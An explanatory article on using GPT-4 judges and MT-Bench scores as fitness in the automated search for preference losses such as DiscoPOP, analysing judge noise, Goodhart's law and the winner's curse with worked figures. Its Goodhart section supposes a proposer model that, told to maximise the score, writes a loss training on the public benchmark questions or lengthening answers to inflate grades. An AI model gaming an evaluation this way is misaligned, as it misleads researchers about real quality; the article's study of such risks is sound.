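# Language-model judges as fitness scores in the automated search for preference losses: judge bias, selection and held-out tests

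## Preference losses, language-model judges and Goodhart's law

A preference loss is a formula for training a language model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. Training changes the model to lower the formula's value, and the formula's shape determines how strongly each pair affects the model and when that effect stops. People wrote the first preference losses by hand. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write them instead. A program trained a model with each candidate loss, and GPT-4, in a second role, graded the model's answers. The grade then went back to the GPT-4 that wrote the losses, as the candidate's fitness score. After about a hundred candidates, they had several losses that scored higher than the handwritten ones, including one they called DiscoPOP.

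The search depends entirely on the judge's grade. A loss can get a high grade because it trains better models, because a training run was lucky, or because the resulting answers fit the judge's biases better than readers' needs, and it is impossible to tell which from the grade alone.

### What a preference loss computes

A developer first trains a chat model on a large body of text, then fine-tunes it on good example answers to produce the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. Preference training comes next. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual recipe, in which the SFT model generates two answers to each prompt and a human labeller marks the better one. Training then starts from two copies of the SFT model, updating one and keeping the other, the reference model, frozen.

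Write π for the model in training, π₀ for the reference, A for the preferred answer and B for the rejected one. The log-ratio difference is

ρ = [log π(A) − log π₀(A)] − [log π(B) − log π₀(B)]

ρ starts at zero because the model and the reference are initially identical. It grows as the model's probability of A relative to B rises above the reference's.

The other quantity is β, a positive number that sets how closely the model stays to its reference. It comes from an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first fit a reward model to the pairs and then train the language model to maximise its reward minus β times its divergence from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues used the fact that, for the best model under that objective, the reward of any answer equals β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting B's reward from A's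 cancels the prompt term and leaves βρ. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of pairwise choice, the probability that a rater prefers A is then 1/(1 + exp(−βρ)). The direct preference optimization (DPO) loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, so DPO doesn't need a separate reward model.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, pointed out that the logistic curve is only one option. Take a function f of a single number, average f(βρ) over the pairs, and the result is a preference loss. They ask that f be convex and slope downward at zero, so that training sets off in the right direction. Three hand-made losses serve as the usual baselines:

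- DPO uses the logistic function, f(x) = log(1 + exp(−x)).
- SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses the hinge, f(x) = max(0, 1 − x).
- IPO (identity preference optimization) uses the square, f(x) = (x − 1)².

The hinge loss here is adapted from *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023). The original loss compares the probabilities that the trained model gives the two answers, without using a reference model, and adds a separate term that keeps the model close to its fine-tuned starting point.

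Now take one pair, with β = 0.05, the value in the DiscoPOP search. Suppose training has raised log π(A) from −40 to −36 and lowered log π(B) from −38 to −44. The change on A is 4 and the change on B is −6, so ρ = 10 and βρ = 0.5. That pair has a logistic loss of 0.474, a hinge loss of 0.5 and a squared loss of 0.25. The same arithmetic for other values of ρ gives:

| ρ | βρ | Logistic (DPO) | Hinge (SLiC) | Squared (IPO) |
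|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.313 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 2 | 0.127 | 0 | 1 |

The losses diverge in the bottom rows. The hinge loss stops pushing on a pair once βρ reaches 1. The squared loss penalizes values above 1, which pulls the model back. The logistic loss keeps falling as βρ grows, so DPO keeps pushing, ever more weakly, on pairs it already ranks correctly. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) derives the squared loss to fix this. It shows that if raters always prefer A to B, the optimal DPO model gives B a probability of zero however large β is, and every preference looks that certain in a data set with only one verdict per pair.

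In practice, the choice of f may matter less than all this suggests. Tang and colleagues trained summarisation models with a range of functions and values of β, treating an 11-billion-parameter preference model as ground truth. The functions reached similar peaks, but at different values of β, near 1 for the squared loss and near 10 for most of the others. The formulas partly explain this. Near the starting point, a loss holds the model to its reference with strength β·|f″(0)/f′(0)|, which is β for the squared loss and β/2 for the logistic loss. Lu and colleagues kept β at 0.05 for every candidate, so some of the difference between two losses in their search may come from how tightly each one holds the model to its reference. A user of plain DPO could get the same effect by changing β.

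### Why the training loss cannot rank the candidates

Every training run reports the final value of its loss, but these values can't be used to rank candidates because they have no common unit. In the row for ρ = 10, the same model scores 0.474, 0.5 and 0.25 under different losses, which is no evidence that the squared loss trained it best. Even the scale of a single loss is a matter of convention. The code that Lu and colleagues showed to GPT-4 defines IPO as (ρ − 1/(2β))², which at β = 0.05 gives an untrained pair a loss of 100, whereas the form above gives 1. A search for the lowest final value would end at f = 0, which no formula with non-negative values can beat and from which the model learns nothing.

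A low loss does not guarantee success even when the formula stays fixed. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a model can reach zero IPO loss on a pair and still rank the pair wrongly. The loss is zero when the model has shifted by a fixed amount relative to the reference, and that shift can be too small to correct the ranking. With the coded version and β = 0.05, the target is ρ = 10. If the reference model gives the wrong answer a log probability 15 units higher than the right one, a model with zero loss still gives it one 5 units higher. When Zhao and colleagues trained directly on human feedback pairs, the loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer and never settled.

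Accuracy, the share of pairs outside the training set that the model ranks correctly, can be compared across losses because a percentage means the same thing for each one. But Lu and colleagues found that results on such pairs did not correlate strongly with the grades. Of the four losses whose curves they plotted, DiscoPOP had the worst accuracy, but its grade was 7.916 out of 10, against 7.888 for DPO and 7.881 for SLiC, though gaps that small may not mean much. People want good answers from a chat model, so the direct way to score a loss is to have the model write some answers and have somebody read them.

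### What a judge does

Human readers would be the natural choice, but they are slow and expensive, and each new candidate in a search has to wait for the verdict on the last. A judge is a language model that reads the answers instead. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of this practice. It describes one judge that sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie, and another that sees a single answer and scores it. Either can also be given a reference solution, which helps with mathematics.

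Their case for judges rests on agreement with people. Leaving ties aside, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. With ties counted, the figures on first-turn answers drop to 66% and 63%, where random voting would give 33%. The averages hide a spread that matters for a search. Agreement between GPT-4 and humans was about 70% when the two models under comparison were close in strength, and nearly 100% when they were far apart. Candidate losses all start from the same SFT model and the same pairs, so the models they produce probably sit close together, which is where judge and humans differ most. (Humans presumably differ more among themselves there, too.)

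MT-Bench, the fitness score in the DiscoPOP search, comes from the same paper. It consists of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, reasoning, mathematics and coding. In one question, the model first writes a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrites it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. The judge sees one model's conversation at a time and scores each turn out of ten, and the MT-Bench score is the average of the 160 grades. Because the judge has no rival answer for comparison, it has to keep its standard consistent from one model to the next.

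In AlpacaEval 2.0, the model under test and a fixed opponent, normally GPT-4 Turbo, each answer 805 single-turn instructions (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). A judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two answers and outputs a probability that the tested model's is better. The average of those probabilities is the win rate. Because judges tend to favour longer answers, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choices from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate. This correction raised the win rate's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

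Language-model judges have since become standard tools. *FairJudge* (2026) presents them as a practical way to evaluate and align models, with MT-Bench among the benchmarks that established the protocol.

### Goodhart's law in a search over losses

A judge's grade is a proxy for what people would think of the answers. It works tolerably well on models that nobody chose for their grades, but a search chooses models for their grades. The economist Charles Goodhart warned in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people use it for control. The more familiar wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, goes back to Strathern in 1997, according to *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018).

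*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the failures the law covers into four types, which often occur together. The examples below are invented, but each could happen in a search over losses.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs whenever a measure equals the goal plus a random error, because selecting for a high measure also selects for a high error. If twenty losses train equally good models, their grades will still differ, and the top grade will be due to luck. If the losses do differ in quality, the winner is probably better than average, but by less than its grade suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts its players on height alone. This effect occurs with every imperfect measure, though it is debatable whether it deserves Goodhart's name, since the measure still tracks the goal.

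In the *extremal* variant, selection reaches a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. The agreement figures for GPT-4 come from answers by the chat models of 2023. A loss that drove its model far from the reference model might produce answers unlike any of those, such as a four-page list in reply to a yes-or-no question, and the figures are no evidence of how well the judge agrees with human readers on such answers. Tang and colleagues observed a related pattern, in which the win rate first rose and then fell as training carried their models further from the starting point. In that experiment, though, the proxy was the training loss itself, and nobody was selecting on a judge's grade.

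*Causal* Goodhart requires an intervention. Better answers are often longer because they cover more material, so length and quality are correlated in ordinary data. A proposer that learns the link between length and grades could write a loss that lengthens answers directly. Grades would then rise even though the answers covered no more material.

The *adversarial* variant involves a second agent with its own goal. In a discovery loop, GPT-4 could be that agent, because its prompt instructs it to maximise the fitness score and does not mention readers. The MT-Bench questions are public and a loss is executable code, so a capable enough proposer could add a few lines that train the model on those questions. Its loss could then top the ranking despite being no better than DPO.

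El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the harm from optimizing a measure depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does damage. Long tails make the damage possible. Random error in an average of 160 bounded grades should have thin tails. Long-tailed error comes from losses that happen to exploit a weakness in the judge. These losses are rare but badly overrated, and a long search has more chances to find one.

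The DiscoPOP team anticipated part of this problem. Sakana AI, where two of the team's members worked, explained that they retested the best losses on AlpacaEval 2.0 and other tasks to avoid overfitting to MT-Bench. Those tests help show whether a gain survives elsewhere, but not whether the original lead was larger than the noise in the score, or whether it came from something that raises the judge's scores without making the answers better for readers. A second test with a GPT-4 judge is a weak check on that last possibility, since the two judges may well have similar biases.

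## How one candidate loss gets its score, and how exact the score is

Lu and colleagues trained one model with each candidate loss and scored it once on MT-Bench. The best discovered loss beat DPO by only 0.09 points out of 10, so the ranking is meaningful only if training and scoring another model with the same loss would give nearly the same score.

### From prompt to score

The search is a long conversation with GPT-4. The opening instructions describe GPT-4 as a machine-learning researcher testing loss functions. Each time, GPT-4 is asked to give its reasoning, a name for the loss and Python code. The code takes as input the four log probabilities that the trained model and the reference model assign to the preferred and rejected answers. GPT-4 may add its own constants, but β stays at 0.05.

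GPT-4 then sees the code and scores of four known losses: DPO (7.8875), hinge (7.88125), IPO (7.84) and KTO (7.603). KTO, or Kahneman-Tversky optimization, borrows from a psychological theory of how people weigh gains against losses. From there, every proposal goes through the same steps:

1. A unit test runs the code on a small input and checks, among other things, that it returns one loss value per pair. If the code fails, GPT-4 gets the error message and tries again.
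2. The program trains a model with the new loss. The starting point is a fine-tuned version of Gemma, a 7-billion-parameter model from Google, and the training pairs come from a public data set of about 7,000 called Argilla DPO Mix 7K. Training takes about 30 minutes on eight A100 GPUs.
3. GPT-4 grades the model's MT-Bench answers, and the program sends the average back as the loss's "fitness" with a request for the next proposal.

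GPT-4 is given the earlier proposals and their scores each time it writes a new one. It seems to use the scores, because a version without them found fewer improvements when Lu and colleagues tried the method on image classification. Training with the 100 or so preference losses, spread over several runs, took roughly 50 hours. Lu and colleagues report no repeat runs of the same candidate.

### What one grade is worth

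An MT-Bench score averages 160 grades, so multiplying it by 160 recovers the total. DPO's total is 1,262 and the hinge loss's is 1,261. A single grade point, on one turn of one question, separates them. The totals for the losses that Lu and colleagues listed as their best, along with three of the baselines, are:

| Loss | How it works | Score | Total | Lead over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBAQL | Logistic and exponential, mixed by the spread of ρ in the batch | 7.978 | 1,276.5 | +14.5 |
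| AQL | Logistic and hinge, mixed by ρ | 7.953 | 1,272.5 | +10.5 |
| PADLL | Logistic, with half weight on pairs where ρ is negative | 7.941 | 1,270.5 | +8.5 |
| AQFL | Logistic and hinge, mixed by ρ's distance from a moving threshold | 7.931 | 1,269 | +7 |
| CELL | Logistic and exponential in equal parts | 7.925 | 1,268 | +6 |
| DiscoPOP | Logistic and exponential, mixed by ρ | 7.916 | 1,266.5 | +4.5 |
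| PFL | Logistic on pairs the model ranks correctly, hinge on the rest | 7.900 | 1,264 | +2 |
| DPO | Logistic | 7.888 | 1,262 | 0 |
| SLiC | Hinge | 7.881 | 1,261 | −1 |
| KTO | Separate terms for preferred and rejected answers | 7.603 | 1,216.5 | −45.5 |

If the judge had scored 15 of DPO's 160 turns one point higher, DPO would have topped the table. A one-point change on five turns would have been enough to erase DiscoPOP's lead.

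GPT-4 left β out of the code for PFL, which amounts to setting β to 1, twenty times the value in the other runs. PFL still scored within two grade points of DPO. Perhaps β matters little here, or perhaps the changes in PFL cancelled each other out, but a score that hardly moves after such a change is not a sensitive measure.

In the published paper's checklist, Lu and colleagues say that their results tables give standard errors. The tables for the later tests do, but the MT-Bench table doesn't.

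### One run of the search

Lu and colleagues printed the full log of one run. GPT-4 made 18 proposals, four of which failed the unit test. The other 14 scored as follows:

| | Change to the loss | Score | Grade points from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DPO with a small fixed margin | 7.709 | −28.5 |
| 2 | DPO with a margin that depends on the model's confidence | 7.519 | −59 |
| 3 | Logistic plus hinge | 7.738 | −24 |
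| 4 | The same, with more weight on logistic | 7.856 | −5 |
| 5 | The same, with weights that depend on ρ | 7.669 | −35 |
| 6 | Square of the logistic loss | 7.601 | about −46 |
| 7 | Extra weight on hard pairs | 7.841 | −7.5 |
| 8 | DPO with β halved | 7.869 | −3 |
| 9 | Label smoothing | 6.425 | −234 |
| 10 | Weights that decay within the batch | 7.872 | −2.5 |
| 11 | PADLL | 7.941 | +8.5 |
| 12 | PADLL with a small margin | 7.613 | −44 |
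| 13 | Separate margins for the two answers | 7.525 | −58 |
| 14 | Loss scaled by distance from the reference | 7.331 | −89 |

Only PADLL beat DPO. The sixth score appears in the log as 7.60062893…, which cannot be the average of 160 grades given in whole or half points. It equals 1,208.5 divided by 159, so one grade is probably missing, perhaps because the judge's reply contained no readable number. With that grade included, the average would have been between about 7.55 and 7.62. The difference would hardly matter for this loss, but a missing grade could easily change the order of the top losses.

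GPT-4 comments on each score before making its next proposal, and some of the comments are wrong. After the first result, it wrote that the margin loss had beaten hinge and IPO, but both had scored higher. After the third, it wrote that the combined loss had "slightly outperformed" the DPO baseline, which had scored 24 grade points higher.

In other comments, GPT-4 gets the order of the scores right but draws too much from it. The tenth loss scored 7.871875 and the eighth 7.86875, a difference of half a grade point over the whole test. GPT-4 cited this difference as a sign that emphasizing recent training samples helps, and it developed the idea into PADLL. The run's one success therefore came from a difference that was almost certainly meaningless. This doesn't count against PADLL itself, but it makes GPT-4's explanations poor evidence for why a loss works.

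GPT-4 also drew the wrong conclusion from the label-smoothing result. Label smoothing treats each preference label as slightly uncertain, to keep a model from becoming overconfident. GPT-4 made a mistake in the code, and the resulting loss is lowest when 1/(1 + exp(−βρ)) equals 0.45, so it trains the model to lean slightly towards the *rejected* answers. The unit test could not detect this. The problem did show up in the score of 6.425, by far the worst in the log, but GPT-4 attributed the poor score to label smoothing as a method and moved on.

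The last loss in the log has a different flaw. It equals zero, its lowest possible value, when the model is identical to its reference. Training starts at that point, so it cannot lower the loss any further. The score of 7.331 may then be close to what the SFT model would get with no preference training. If so, DPO adds roughly 89 grade points to the SFT model's result, and the best discovered loss adds another 14.5.

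Lu and colleagues also plot this run as a curve of the best score so far, which climbs in steps from the first proposal to PADLL. The curve leaves out the baselines that GPT-4 saw at the start, and every step except the last is below DPO's score. A best-so-far curve cannot fall, so it would also climb if every candidate were equally good and the scores differed only by luck.

### The same loss, scored more than once

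The cleanest way to measure the noise is to train with DPO several times and compare the scores. Lu and colleagues don't report doing this, but their log contains something close to it, because two of GPT-4's proposals are effectively the same as DPO.

The first proposal subtracts a margin of 0.1 from ρ before multiplying by β, which shifts βρ by 0.005 when β is 0.05. This changes the logistic loss's gradient on a pair by at most half a percent, so the first proposal was in practice a rerun of DPO. Yet it scored 7.709, which is 28.5 grade points below DPO. That gap is about twice the lead of the best discovered loss.

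The tenth proposal was supposed to give newer samples more weight, but its code weights the pairs by their position in the batch. Each GPU processed two pairs at a time. One gets a weight of 0.9 and the other a weight of 1, and the code divides both by 1.9. The optimizer, AdamW, scales its updates by the recent size of the gradients, so dividing both weights by the same number has little effect. The loss is in effect DPO with slightly more weight on an arbitrary one of every two pairs. The proposal scored 7.872.

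With the original 7.888, that makes three scores for essentially one loss, with a standard deviation of about 0.10, or 16 grade points. Two runs of the same loss would then typically differ by about 0.14, more than the 0.09 between DBAQL and DPO. Three scores give a very rough estimate, so the true spread could be half as large or several times larger. Even so, a lead of 0.03, like DiscoPOP's, would look solid only with an unusually lucky set of runs.

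The twelfth proposal is also a near-copy, of PADLL. It adds a margin of 0.2, which shifts βρ by 0.01 and halves the weight of pairs with ρ below 0.2 instead of below zero. By the end of a comparable DPO run the average ρ is around 32, so few pairs should fall between 0 and 0.2. PADLL scored 7.941 and the near-copy 7.613, a difference of 52.5 grade points. GPT-4's explanation was that the margin may have been "too punitive" on pairs close to the boundary. Every pair starts at ρ = 0, so the two losses do differ in the first few steps, which makes this comparison less clean than the one between DPO and the margin loss. Even so, noise seems a more likely explanation for the difference in scores than the margin.

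DBAQL, the top scorer, also ends up close to DPO. Its mix shifts almost entirely to the logistic part once the values of ρ in a batch differ by more than a few units, and the formula is then DPO with a β of about 0.056. Early in training, however, the loss also rewards the model for driving the values of ρ apart, which DPO does not do.

The results table also lists a second DPO model, the official one released by Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models. It used the same starting model and data as Lu and colleagues' own DPO model but scored 7.810, about 12 grade points lower. That gap is nearly as large as DBAQL's lead.

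The published settings match, so a difference in recipe probably doesn't explain it. Hugging Face's *Model Card for Zephyr 7B Gemma* gives the same learning rate, batch size, schedule and number of passes over the data as the DiscoPOP search. It doesn't list β, but it reports the final log probability of the preferred answers and their average reward, which is β times the change in their log probability since the start of training. If two runs start from the same model and use the same β, dividing the difference in their rewards by the difference in their final log probabilities gives β. Two users reran the recipe and uploaded their results, both under the name *zephyr-7b-gemma-dpo*. The official run and the first rerun differ by 0.473 in reward and 9.38 in log probability, which gives β ≈ 0.05, the value in the DiscoPOP search.

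These reruns also show how much training results can vary. All three runs list the same settings and random seed, though they used different software versions. The average log probability of the preferred answers started near −363 and ended at −430 in the official run, −421 in the first rerun and −446 in the second rerun (*zephyr-7b-gemma-dpo*), so it fell about 40% further in the second rerun than in the first. (DPO only needs the preferred answers to become more likely relative to the rejected ones, and here both became less likely.) The share of test pairs with positive ρ barely differed between runs, at 72% to 73%. Neither rerun has an MT-Bench score, so it is unclear how much this variation affects the grades.

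The 7.810 was probably copied from the model card, which gives 7.81, since 160 grades in whole or half points cannot average 7.810. If it was copied, Hugging Face graded its own model, possibly with a different version of GPT-4, and part of the gap may come from the judge.

### Where the noise comes from

A chat model generates text partly at random, so the same model gives different answers each time. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the effect on mathematics benchmarks by sampling answers from DPO models with five different seeds. The standard deviation ranged from 0.23 to 5.70 percentage points, depending on the benchmark and the model. Mathematics may be an extreme case, because a single wrong step can make an answer wrong, while a slightly different travel blog post should get a similar grade.

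The judge also adds noise. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open-weight models compare pairs of MT-Bench conversations three times under identical settings. The most consistent judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Each judge's agreement with itself, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was between 0.27 and 0.56, well below the usual threshold of 0.8. However, these judges were choosing between two answers or declaring a tie, while GPT-4 in the DiscoPOP search graded one answer at a time.

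In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), which covers single-answer grading, judges rated each answer ten times with moderately random sampling. At least one rating in five differed from the judge's most common rating for that answer. If one grade in five moved up or down by a point at random, the total of the 160 MT-Bench grades would typically shift by √(160 × 0.2), or about 6 points. That exceeds DiscoPOP's lead over DPO but not DBAQL's. Lu and colleagues used the standard settings of Zheng and colleagues' grading software, and a judge that samples less randomly would vary less.

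Averages are steadier than single grades because random errors partly cancel. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, GPT-4o Mini scored the same 200 answers per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the averages were narrow enough to tell strong models from weak ones, but about as wide as the typical gap between models adjacent in the ranking. The top losses in the DiscoPOP table are similarly close together.

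MT-Bench also has only 80 questions. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) resampled the benchmark results of 20 leading chat models to get a 95% confidence interval for each model, then counted the pairs of models whose intervals did not overlap. MT-Bench separated 22.6% of the pairs, or 43 out of 190. AlpacaEval 2.0 with length control separated 83.2%, and Arena-Hard-Auto, their own benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, separated 87.4%. This test is strict, and some of the unseparated pairs probably do differ. But the 20 models, which ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 2, should be easier to separate than the models in a search over losses, which are much more alike.

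In the same study, MT-Bench had a high rank correlation with human votes, at 0.90. But a benchmark can put 20 models in roughly the right order and still not show which of two similar models is better. The correlation is a reason to trust MT-Bench for rough rankings, but the search used it to compare similar models.

The second task is demanding. If the 160 turns are independent, a total lead of 14.5 points is at least twice its standard error only if the turn-by-turn differences between the two models' grades have a standard deviation of at most 0.57. With whole-number grades, the judge would have to give both models the same grade on about two thirds of the turns and never put them more than one point apart on the rest. That seems unlikely for open-ended questions with partly random answers.

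The training seed is the remaining source of noise, and the evidence on it is mixed. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each of 20 preference losses and tested it on grade-school mathematics problems. The model answered without sampling and a program checked the answers, so neither random wording nor a judge could add noise. DPO averaged 49.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and the hinge loss averaged 49.9%. None of the other losses was significantly better than DPO after correction for the number of comparisons. The best of them led DPO by 4.1 points, which might have looked like a real improvement in a single run.

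The size of the spread in that study is uncertain. Li found that a bug had kept the seed from changing the order of the training data. After Li fixed it, three new DPO runs had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, while two runs with a 3-billion-parameter model scored 16.5% and 12.4%. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also reports a small spread, of 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points over three seeds. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) used DPO to train a model to describe its own internal states. This raised the main score by 0.089 over the SFT model, with a standard deviation of 0.010 across five seeds.

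Those last two results are more consistent with the DiscoPOP log than they first appear, because both compare DPO with something clearly better or worse. On MT-Bench, too, the gap between DPO and an apparently untrained model (89 grade points) is several times the estimated noise of 16. One run is enough to show that DPO works, but telling DPO from a slightly different loss is much harder. If the estimate of 0.10 per run is right, it would take about ten training runs of each loss for DBAQL's lead to reach twice its standard error, and about a hundred for DiscoPOP's. These run counts don't account for the top losses having been chosen for their high scores, which inflates their apparent leads.

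### GPT-4's part in the training data

GPT-4 wrote the losses, graded the results and helped to make the training data. According to Hugging Face, GPT-4 ranked the answers in Argilla DPO Mix 7K, and ChatGPT generated the dialogues used to train the SFT model. Lu and colleagues describe the pairs as a filtered mix of three data sets, covering multi-turn conversation, instruction following, and qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The preferences that the models learned during the search came largely from GPT-4, although Lu and colleagues assume a human rater in their mathematical background section, as papers on preference losses usually do.

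An MT-Bench score in this search therefore partly measures how well a loss trains a model to match GPT-4's preferences. Those preferences often match people's, so a model trained with a loss that does this well may also give answers that people prefer. The search used the same pairs to train a model with each candidate loss, so GPT-4's biases could raise all the scores without changing their order. They would distort the ranking only if some losses passed them on more strongly than others.

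More runs, more questions and repeated grading would reduce the noise but would not fix this problem, because a judge could give a bad answer the same high grade every time. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) has each judge score every answer three times and measures the judge's consistency separately from its agreement with human ratings.

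## How picking the best of many candidates inflates the gain

The seven discovered losses that Lu and colleagues listed are the best of about 100, so good luck probably raised their scores, and most of them would score lower in a second run. This upward bias, called the winner's curse, would appear even with a perfectly fair judge.

### The best of many equal candidates

Call a loss's true quality q, the average score it would get over many repeated runs. The search measures m = q + ε, where ε is the noise in a single run. Noise averages zero, so the score of a loss that somebody picked in advance is right on average. Now suppose that N losses all have the same q and somebody picks the one with the highest score. Its noise is the largest of N draws, which is usually positive. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation e, the winner's expected score is q + κe, where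 κ is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution:

| Number of candidates | 3 | 7 | 14 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ | 0.85 | 1.35 | 1.70 | 2.51 | 3.24 | 3.85 |

κ rises slowly, so the noise level matters more than the length of the search. Halving the noise removes as much of the bias as cutting the search from 100 candidates to six.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the same effect in business decisions. A manager who takes the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, so the chosen option looks worth 0.85 on average. Real differences between the options weaken the effect, because a better option can have the highest estimate without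 a lucky error. According to a later correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007), the expected disappointment is 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, not 0.22 as the original paper reported, and 0.07 when they are three standard deviations apart.

Suppose every loss in the DiscoPOP search was exactly as good as DPO. The two DPO models in the results table differ by 0.078, which gives a very rough estimate of the noise. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of one run, so the gap suggests noise of about 0.055. If that is right, the best of 100 equal losses would lead DPO by about 2.51 × 0.055 = 0.14. With noise of 0.10, the estimate from three nearly identical DPO runs, the expected lead would be 0.25. DBAQL, the actual top scorer, led by 0.09.

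So luck could account for the whole lead. But luck among 100 equal losses would have produced a larger lead than the one observed, and only one of the 14 scored proposals in the printed log beat DPO. Both facts suggest that the losses were not equal. It is more realistic to assume that some candidates matched DPO and the rest were too poor to get the top score, even with luck. In that case, 13 losses as good as DPO would be enough for an expected lead of 0.09 if the noise were 0.055, and three or four would be enough if it were 0.10. So the search could quite easily have produced a table like the published one without finding any loss better than DPO.

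### How much of a lead to believe

Since the candidates differ, some of a high score is probably deserved. To work out how much, suppose that true quality varies between losses, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s², and that the noise has variance e². Measured scores then have variance s² + e², and the best estimate of a loss's true quality, given its score m, is

μ + [s² / (s² + e²)] × (m − μ)

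The fraction in brackets is the credible share, the true variance divided by the total variance. The share is zero if all the losses are equally good, and the best estimate for each is then the group average. If there is no noise, the share is one and the scores need no adjustment. Smith and Winkler recommended Bayesian adjustments of this kind as a form of "disciplined skepticism".

Although the formula does not include the number of candidates, a longer search tends to produce a top score further above the average, so removing the same share of that distance lowers the score more. The formula does not change the candidates' ranking if their scores are equally noisy, but it matters when someone compares the winner with a loss from outside the search, such as DPO.

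The log gives the numbers needed for the DiscoPOP search, apart from the noise. Without the miscoded label-smoothing loss, the 13 remaining scores have a mean of 7.70 and a standard deviation of 0.18. DPO's score is about 0.19 above that mean, so most of the proposals were probably worse than DPO. PADLL, the best loss in the log, scored 7.941. Here is what remains of its score at three noise levels, along with the same calculation for DBAQL and DiscoPOP, which assumes that the runs behind them had a similar mean and spread:

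| Noise (standard deviation) | Credible share | PADLL (scored 7.941) | DBAQL (scored 7.978) | DiscoPOP (scored 7.916) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.055 | 90% | 7.917 | 7.951 | 7.895 |
| 0.10 | 68% | 7.864 | 7.890 | 7.847 |
| 0.16 | 19% | 7.745 | 7.752 | 7.740 |

DPO scored 7.888. If the noise is 0.055, PADLL stays ahead of DPO by 0.03. If the noise is 0.10, PADLL falls behind by 0.02, and DBAQL is level with DPO. PADLL and DPO are level when the noise is about 0.083, or 13 grade points over the whole test. Lu and colleagues didn't measure the noise, and the two available estimates are too rough to show whether it is above or below 0.083.

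The third noise level comes from PADLL's near-copy, which scored 7.613. If the two losses are effectively the same, noise as low as 0.055 is hard to believe. The first row predicts a second PADLL score of about 7.92, give or take 0.08, but the actual score was about 0.3 lower, roughly four times that margin. Pooling this pair with the three DPO-like runs gives noise of about 0.16, which would mean that most of the spread in the logged scores is luck. The comparison between the two losses is imperfect, though.

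DPO's own score adds to the uncertainty because it comes from one run, though selection has not inflated it, since nobody picked it for being high. The three DPO-like runs average 7.82, and against that average PADLL is ahead again, even with noise of 0.10.

### Where the normal model fails

The shrinkage rule assumes a normal distribution, and the scores do not fit one very well. The best of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution with the log's mean and spread should be around 8.15. The best score in the whole search was 7.978, and the chance that 100 such draws would all stay at or below that is about one in 400. Perhaps the printed run was unusually varied. Or true quality may have a ceiling near DPO, with a long tail of bad ideas below it. In that case a score above the ceiling is nearly all luck, and the rule overestimates the top losses.

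The tail also affects the spread, and therefore the credible share. Including the broken label-smoothing loss raises the standard deviation from 0.18 to 0.38. The credible share at a noise level of 0.10 then rises from 68% to 93%, which puts PADLL at 7.918, ahead of DPO. Leaving that loss out is reasonable, because a coding mistake in an unrelated loss is not evidence about PADLL. But the log also contains milder failures, and there is no clear rule for which of those to leave out as well.

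The 14 proposals are also not independent draws, since several are variations on earlier ones. This does not reduce the luck, because each training run adds fresh noise even if the loss is a near-copy, but it makes the group average a questionable reference point. PADLL is DPO with less weight on some pairs, so perhaps the right comparison group is losses close to DPO, and an estimate for PADLL should shrink towards DPO's level instead of towards 7.70. Shrinking towards DPO's level would reduce PADLL's lead but could not put it behind DPO. The measured lead is probably too large with either group, but whether any lead remains after shrinkage depends on which group is used.

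### A search that tunes itself to its test

In the calculations so far, selection inflates the winner's score without lowering its true quality. Picking the candidate with the highest noisy score is still better, on average, than picking at random. An iterative search can do worse because it can keep adjusting a candidate to fit the peculiarities of a fixed test.

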